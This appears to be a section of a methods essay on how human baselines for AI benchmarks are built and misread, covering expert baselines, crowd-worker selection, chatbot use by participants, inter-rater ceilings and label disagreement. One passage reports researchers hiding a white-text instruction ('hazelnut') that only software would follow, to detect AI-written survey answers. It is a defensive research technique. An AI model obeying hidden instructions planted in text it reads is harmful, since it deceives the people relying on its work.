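*TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems design research experiments, makes the second kind of claim. Its 24 experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. The models' scores are averages over six runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 was still 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result is more convincing because the comparison is with the best expert attempt rather than the average one.

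Using the best expert as the baseline also makes it harder to interpret the result of a model that falls just short. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert, but because the experts' results varied widely, it may well have been more efficient than the typical expert.

"Best expert" also means the best of about three, not the best of 24. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 averages 1.95. So this kind of baseline rises with the number of people the researchers can afford. In *TasteVal*, an average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary and computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

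### Choosing the people

Selecting workers also raises the score, but by less than their lead in practice. Wang and colleagues admitted workers to SuperGLUE's paid test only if they scored at or above the median on up to 30 practice items. Suppose workers' true accuracies average 85%, with a standard deviation of five points, and everyone answers all 30 items. The better half would average about 91.5% in practice but only about 87.4% on new items, because much of their lead would be luck. If each worker answered only the required minimum of five items, the practice score would measure ability even less reliably, and the admitted workers would be at most about one point better than the average applicant.

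SuperGLUE scored its workers on new items, so their lucky practice answers did not count. The score is fair for the workers it admitted, and too high only if a reader takes it to describe crowd workers in general. The low pass mark that Nangia and Bowman set for GLUE had even less effect.

Voting has a larger effect than selection. If five of the selected workers, each scoring 87.4%, made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Real workers share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Either way, the voted score measures how well a panel of selected workers does together, while a typical applicant would score 85%.

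Researchers sometimes remove a participant after seeing that person's score. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) describes SC-G4, a benchmark of questions intended to expose the weaknesses of language models. After some training, five undergraduates in English programs labeled 100 items and averaged 90.2%. One failed the test, and the average without that person is 92.5%, which implies that they scored about 81%. The test appears to have consisted of the same 100 items. If so, this is the same problem as with Humanity's First Exam, except that the researchers dropped a person instead of a question.

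The paper also gives a third figure, 96.7%, which compares the students' first answers in the main round with the final gold labels. The researchers had produced those labels by checking and revising the same answers, so any mistake the checkers missed counts as correct. The other two figures are 90.2% and 92.5%, and a reader who sees only the highest of the three would think that trained people make a third as many errors as they did on the test.

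### How many crowd workers use AI

A human score can also be too high if participants used a chatbot to write their answers, a possibility researchers have had to consider since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines date from 2019, so they do not have this problem, but newer ones may.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI.

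They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The groups were small, so the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 3–19% and 71–91%), but they are far apart. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, so a good record did not prevent the problem. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person.

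Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Their rules would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted answers in another program. They also could not tell whether a participant had asked a chatbot for an entire answer or only to correct the grammar. The rates they found may not apply to benchmarks, because they studied an opinion survey that required written answers. A worker who only has to click "true" or "false" may find it quicker to guess than to consult a chatbot.

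Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers were obviously machine-written, such as abstract summaries of all the instructions. The researchers had also recently seen open-ended answers containing phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". People can copy or paste without using AI, so 45% probably overestimates AI use in that study.

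*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen some they believed came from AI. The others may have received none or not noticed them. Among the 44, a little over half excluded the suspect answers, and 14% kept at least some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

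Many of the 44 researchers treated unusually fast work as a sign that a participant had used AI, but Xu and Malkin found no support for this. The participants they flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why AI use can raise or lower a score

The earlier formula for lapses also covers workers who let a language model answer. If *p* is the worker's accuracy, *m* the model's and *L* the share of items the worker hands over, the expected score is

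(1 − *L*)*p* + *Lm*.

A worker with 80% accuracy who hands 30% of the items to a model with 95% accuracy scores 84.5%. If the model is only 60% accurate, the worker scores 74%.

Consulting a language model can raise a human score. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions with 55% accuracy on their own, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 71% accuracy after openly consulting a model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

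AI use can also go along with worse answers. Xu and Malkin used one multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, yet only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers suspect that some people used AI to write text and clicked carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect the difference between the platforms more than any effect of AI.

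When workers answer items with a language model, the score no longer measures people, even if it happens to stay the same. If researchers test the same model that the workers used, the gap between the model and the "human" baseline is (1 − *L*)(*m* − *p*), where *L* is the share of answers that came from the model, *m* is the model's accuracy, and *p* is the accuracy of people working alone. With *L* at 30%, the measured gap is 30% smaller than the real one, whichever side is ahead. Voting makes this worse because workers who paste an item into the same model tend to get the same answer, so if three of five do this, its answer will usually win the vote.

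### Preventing and detecting AI answers

Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific participants, but none of another 50 whom they asked to promise not to use AI. A difference that small could easily be chance. Rilla and colleagues cite a study of crowd workers in which up to 24% still used AI after being asked not to.

Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, well below the 83.7% they had flagged without the block. But 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. These people evidently still didn't read the questions, so blocking pasting on a benchmark might make the human score too low instead of too high.

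In the main study that followed their pilot, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added automated tests for bots, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. Sixteen participants followed the instruction and wrote "hazelnut", but the bot tests had marked only two of them as suspicious. Some participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

There is little direct evidence about human comparison groups. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how structurally novel AI writing is, collected human descriptions through Prolific and removed two because they contained subheadings and formatting codes typical of a chatbot. This check misses chatbot text if people remove the formatting before submitting it.

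*Just Be Human* (2026), which tries to tell people from language models by their cognitive biases, recruited 1,000 Prolific participants and excluded 86, mainly for taking too long or failing an attention check. The paper acknowledges that AI may still have written some of the remaining answers. If it did, a detector trained on them would learn to accept some AI answers as human.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a more systematic test. The study found that people and language models gave similar answers to everyday reasoning questions, which could also happen if some participants were bots. The researchers therefore measured how closely each participant's answers matched those of two models. Bots should have formed a separate cluster of unusually close matches, and the researchers found no sign of one. This is good evidence against large numbers of fully automated participants,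 but weaker evidence against occasional chatbot use, which would move a person's answers only slightly toward the model's and would not produce a cluster.

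## What a human ceiling means when people disagree

A model can score meaningfully higher on a benchmark than the rate at which two people agree, so that rate is not a ceiling. Suppose raters each answer 80% of true/false items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the items. A model that is always right agrees with any one rater on 80% of the items, and with a majority vote of five raters on 94%.

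Two people tend to agree less with each other than either would with a perfect model, because both of them make mistakes and the model makes none. Averaging people's answers or taking a vote removes much of that human error, so a model can outscore every individual when researchers compare it with the consensus. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) reports that Richie and colleagues confirmed with simulations in 2022 that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's performance.

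The same confusion can arise when researchers compare one person with a consensus. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models reproduce human judgments on 20 datasets. As an "upper bound", they used the average agreement between one rater and all the raters combined, which is a typical individual's score rather than a limit. On ratings of recipes, that figure was 0.65, and OpenAI's GPT-4o exceeded it with 0.78.

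### Eighty raters and an automatic scorer

A study of spoken English has enough raters to show how far apart these figures can be. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses an archive of 140 recorded role-plays, nearly all by learners of English. About 80 trained raters had scored each recording from 0 to 10 on fluency and nine other criteria. Uehara's automatic scorer combines measurements of pauses and speaking speed with a language model's judgment of the transcript, and Uehara did not fit it to the human ratings.

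The table gives rank correlations for fluency, where 1 means two sets of scores put the recordings in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two raters with each other, on average | 0.393 |
| One rater with the consensus, on average | 0.621 |
| The median rater with the consensus | 0.733 |
| The automatic scorer with the consensus | 0.818 |
| The best rater with the consensus | 0.88 |
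| A perfect scorer with the consensus (theoretical) | 0.99 |

The theoretical figure comes from a simple model of rating. Each rating is the sum of *T*, the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give the recording, and an error that is unrelated to *T* and to other raters' errors. The reliability of one rater, *r*₁, is the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from *T*. The reliability of the consensus, α, is the same share for the average of all the raters. Averaging *k* raters leaves the variance of *T* unchanged but divides the error variance by *k*, so

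α = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁).

With 80 raters and an *r*₁ of 0.371, α is 0.979.

A perfect scorer would report *T* itself, so their correlation with the consensus would be the covariance of *T* and the consensus divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the errors are unrelated to *T*, that covariance equals the variance of *T*. The correlation is therefore the standard deviation of *T* divided by that of the consensus, which is √α. With α = 0.979, it is about 0.99.

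For one rater and the average of the others, the covariance is again the variance of *T*, but now both sets of scores contain errors. The correlation is therefore √*r*₁ × √α, or

√(*r*₁α) = √(0.371 × 0.979) ≈ 0.60.

This is close to the 0.621 that Uehara measured directly. The same reasoning gives a correlation of *r*₁ (0.37) between two raters and √*r*₁ (0.61) between a perfect scorer and one rater. Even if a benchmark used a single person's ratings as its key, a perfect scorer would match them much better than another person would.

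To support a claim that a model beats the average individual, its score should be compared with the figure for one rater against the consensus, about 0.60 to 0.62 here, because the model is scored against the same consensus. The pairwise figure of 0.393 is too low for this comparison. The 0.99 is the upper limit on any score against this consensus, but no person in the study came near it.

The average may also be too easy a target, since the median rater reached 0.733 and a minority of poor raters must have pulled the average down. Uehara's scorer beats both figures and agrees with the consensus better than 81% of the raters do. By the formulas above, the average of three raters would correlate with the consensus at about 0.79 and the average of four at about 0.83, so the scorer does only about as well as a panel of three or four.

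Including a rater's own score in the consensus makes little difference when there are 80 raters. With three raters of the same reliability, it raises the expected correlation between the rater and the consensus from 0.45 to 0.76. Many of the datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues used have about three raters, so a human figure from them could depend heavily on this choice.

High reliability also does not show that the consensus is right, because *T* includes everything the raters have in common. If most of them marked speakers down for an accent when they should have been judging fluency, a scorer would have to do the same to reach 0.99.

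Models do not always outscore an individual person, even when a higher score is possible. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared 18 models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes. On a typical page, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, a reader shared 0.6 more sentences with another reader than position and length would predict, 0.8 more with the consensus of other readers, and 0.7 more with the best model. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

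### Comparing a model with the average and people with each other

*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are easy to misread as proof of superhuman performance. Raters scored 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity and consistency with the caption. At least three people rated each figure, and their average score became the answer key. The table shows the results for overall quality.

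| Comparison | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best system with the average human rating | 93.4% | 0.418 |
| A constant answer of 8.13 with the average human rating | 87.9% | 0.565 |
| One rater with the average of the others | Not reported | 0.70 |
| Two raters with each other | 71.5% | Not reported |

The system appears to lead people by 22 points, but a program that gave every figure 8.13, the average for the whole set, would lead them by 16. Most published figures get about 8, so 8.13 is rarely far from a figure's average rating. Two people's ratings differ more often because each person has their own standard and makes mistakes.

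Some of the gap comes from changing what a person is compared with. If rating errors follow a bell curve, a person who is within one point of another rater 71.5% of the time would be within one point of the average of three other raters about 81% of the time, even though their judgment is no better.

Deng and colleagues warn that the two percentages measure different things. The average error of one rater against the others, 0.70, is more comparable to the system's 0.418. But the constant answer also has an error below 0.70, so a low error on this test is not evidence of good judgment. A rank correlation would not reward the constant answer, which ranks nothing. The best system's rank correlation with the average rating is 0.598, but the paper gives no human equivalent. The results therefore do not show whether the system judges figures better than a typical rater.

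### Disagreement that careful people still have

The formulas so far treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer. Careless clicks are noise, but careful readers can also understand the same sentence differently. Researchers need many answers to each item, and some check on the people giving them, to tell the two apart.

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings on Mechanical Turk for each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 more who had given too few usable answers. They also dropped pairs with too few ratings, leaving 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

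If people disagreed only because of noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single hump around the true answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the combined model generally predicted the held-out ratings better when it used more than one curve. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

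Random clicking would widen a single peak in the ratings, but it would not produce a second peak that reappears in new ratings. Several hasty readers taking the same shortcut could produce one. That is less likely here because no sentence was longer than 20 words. Still, the raters earned only 30 cents for 20 pairs, so they had little reason to think hard.

People disagreed more when they saw more context. In a follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a pair of words, the sentences containing them, or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. However, the evidence that raters split into groups with different opinions also grew between words and sentences, which fatigue alone should not cause. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people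 judge isolated words by their usual meanings, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret in their own way.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, guarded against carelessness much more strictly. They built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They took two thirds of the items from SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the five original labels agreed.

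Workers first had to answer five easy items correctly, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI version failed. Those who passed then practiced on 10 to 12 items with feedback. During the real work, about one item in ten was a hidden check with an answer that more than 95% of an earlier group had given. The system blocked anyone who fell below 75% on these checks or missed four in a row. Workers averaged about 92% on the clear items once they had some experience.

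That 92% allows a rough test of carelessness. If it were the only cause of disagreement, about eight of the 100 workers would give the wrong answer on a typical item. Two items from SNLI show how the real votes differed:

- A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. Is she listening to music? Three of the five original workers said yes, which made that the gold label. In the new vote, 93 of 100 said that the text does not settle it.
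- A person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. Is the person falling to safety? Again, three of the original five said yes. The new vote split 50 to 50.

On the headphones item, the original disagreement largely disappeared when more people answered under supervision, and the seven people who dissented are about as many as occasional slips would produce. Slips cannot explain the even split on the parachute item. Some readers evidently assume that a parachute is there to bring a person down safely, while others notice that the text does not mention danger.

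The new majority label differed from the old label on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. The selected items were the most contested ones, and the changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

Nie and colleagues then hired 100 new people to label 200 items from each set. The table compares their majority vote with RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model tested on these items.

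| | Old key (3 of 5 votes) | New key (majority of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the fresh panel, SNLI items | 77.5% | 94% |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI items | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| Vote of the fresh panel, MNLI items | 66% | 86% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI items | 67.4% | 63.5% |

On the MNLI items, the model is level with the vote of 100 people under the old answer key and 22 points behind it under the new one. The people gave the same answers in both cases, so their 66% under the old key reflects the key, which often depended on one person's vote, more than how well they read. Even under the new key, the votes of two panels of 100 disagreed on 14% of the MNLI items, presumably because many of those votes were close.

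### What "conservative" needs in order to mean something

It makes sense to call a low score on the headphones item conservative, because a worker who read more carefully would probably switch to the answer that 93 of 100 gave. On the parachute item, more effort or reading skill will not move workers toward either answer, so individuals will average 50% whichever answer is in the key.

A label convention would change the human ceiling. The instructions told workers to choose whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, but not how much ordinary background knowledge they could use. With a rule against assuming why someone is using a parachute, most trained workers would probably answer "neither". Detailed guidelines increased agreement in this way in the hate-speech experiment. Such a rule makes one reasonable reading official, so researchers can test people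 who have learned it to see whether a baseline understates what people can do. Without the rule, a low score may only mean that the answer key matches one group's reading and not another's, as when WiC's key differed from most of the Copenhagen participants' answers on the word "picture".

Nie and colleagues propose asking models to predict how people's answers divide. On a distance scale where 0 means identical, the two human panels' answers to the MNLI items were 0.07 apart. The 2020 models were at least 0.31 from the human answers, no better than assigning equal probability to every label. The distance between two panels gives a human comparison that does not depend on a convention.

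### Limits without a trusted key

Where an item does have one right answer, researchers can sometimes bound human accuracy without knowing it. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two people give the same label whenever both are right. Call their accuracies *a* and *b*. If one person's being right does not make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least *a* × *b* of the time, so they must agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives

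average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

If annotators agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 90%. This limit applies to the average annotator, not to the best one or to a vote. The strict version also pairs each annotator with themselves. These pairs always agree, which loosens the limit when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues mostly use an approximate version that leaves these pairs out, and its limit can be slightly too low if annotators differ in accuracy.

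For the model, they need a lower limit on accuracy. They show that the model's agreement with the combined human labels provides one, as long as the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake when the combined label is wrong. If this lower limit exceeds the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

| Task | Upper limit for the average annotator (approximate / strict) | Best model's lower limit | Confidence that the model is ahead |
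|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.9% / 90.4% | 91.9% | Over 99.9% |
| SST-2, positive or negative reviews | 93.9% / 96.0% | 97.1% | 47–62% |
| SST-5, five degrees of sentiment | 66.0% / 79.0% | 59.1% | None, since the model's limit is lower |

The confidence figures account only for the limited number of test items and are calculated as if the assumptions were true. Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten crowd workers picked the most common color or shape in 100 computer-generated images. Both assumptions held. On the color task, for instance, an annotator was right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right.

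This is weak support for SNLI, because the assumption about the model is most doubtful when the model has learned from human labels. The image models learned from generated pictures whose contents were known exactly. SNLI models learn from crowd workers' labels, and if they have learned to repeat predictable errors in the answer key, the certificate can be wrong. The method also requires every item to have a true label, which is hard to defend for the parachute example. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers to check the assumptions wherever possible.

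Inoshita estimates a different limit, which is how accurately any person or model can predict the label of one randomly chosen annotator. If 60% of annotators would call a comment joyful, the best possible guess is "joyful", which will be wrong 40% of the time. Averaging this unavoidable error over all items gives the limit.

Most items have only a few labels, which can make the unavoidable error look smaller than it is. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two emotions, so the unavoidable error is 50%. Three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimated error of zero, and split two to one the rest of the time, giving an estimate of 33%. The average estimate is 25%, half the true value. GoEmotions, the main dataset in the study, has 3.4 annotators per comment.

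Estimating the limit from the same labels used to score the model is circular. The estimate fits chance variation in those labels, so a model can appear to exceed a limit that nothing could exceed. Inoshita therefore splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the limit from one and scores the model against the other.

This removes the circularity but not the uncertainty from having so few labels. For one classifier with an error rate of 38.8%, estimates of the unavoidable share of its errors ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning about the estimate, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that held across all the checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable, so the classifier might have a lot of room to improve or almost none.

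Inoshita also tries to correct for careless answers by estimating how often annotators label without regard to the text. On a dataset about irony, this lowered the estimated unavoidable error from at least 20.6% to 13.9%. With about five annotators per text, though, the correction cannot cleanly separate carelessness from real differences in interpretation. ChaosNLI could separate them better because it tested each worker on items with known answers.

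### Models that correct the key

In some fields, experts can settle a disagreement by checking the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, along with their solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each has a hard-to-guess answer, usually a number, and the researchers scored AI systems only on that answer.

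At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made errors on several problems. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

The corrections are convincing because a model is very unlikely to arrive at the right number by chance. They also show how an answer key written by experts can hide human error. The specialists' solutions would have scored 100% by definition while they served as the key, and Astra would have scored less. The same solutions would have lost several points against the corrected key. The formula for wrong labels predicts how many points a faultless solver would lose, but someone has to rework the problems to find which answers are wrong.

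Checking only the items a model appears to miss can still leave its score slightly too high. If the model and the specialist made the same mistake, their answers would match and nobody would have a reason to recheck them. An unbiased review would also include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also noticed that two of their problems had not fully specified which conventions to use, and they adjusted the grading to accept the choices the systems had made. A physicist can resolve such a gap by stating the convention and recalculating, but readers of the parachute sentence have no calculation to redo. A benchmark maker therefore has to choose a convention or accept both answers.
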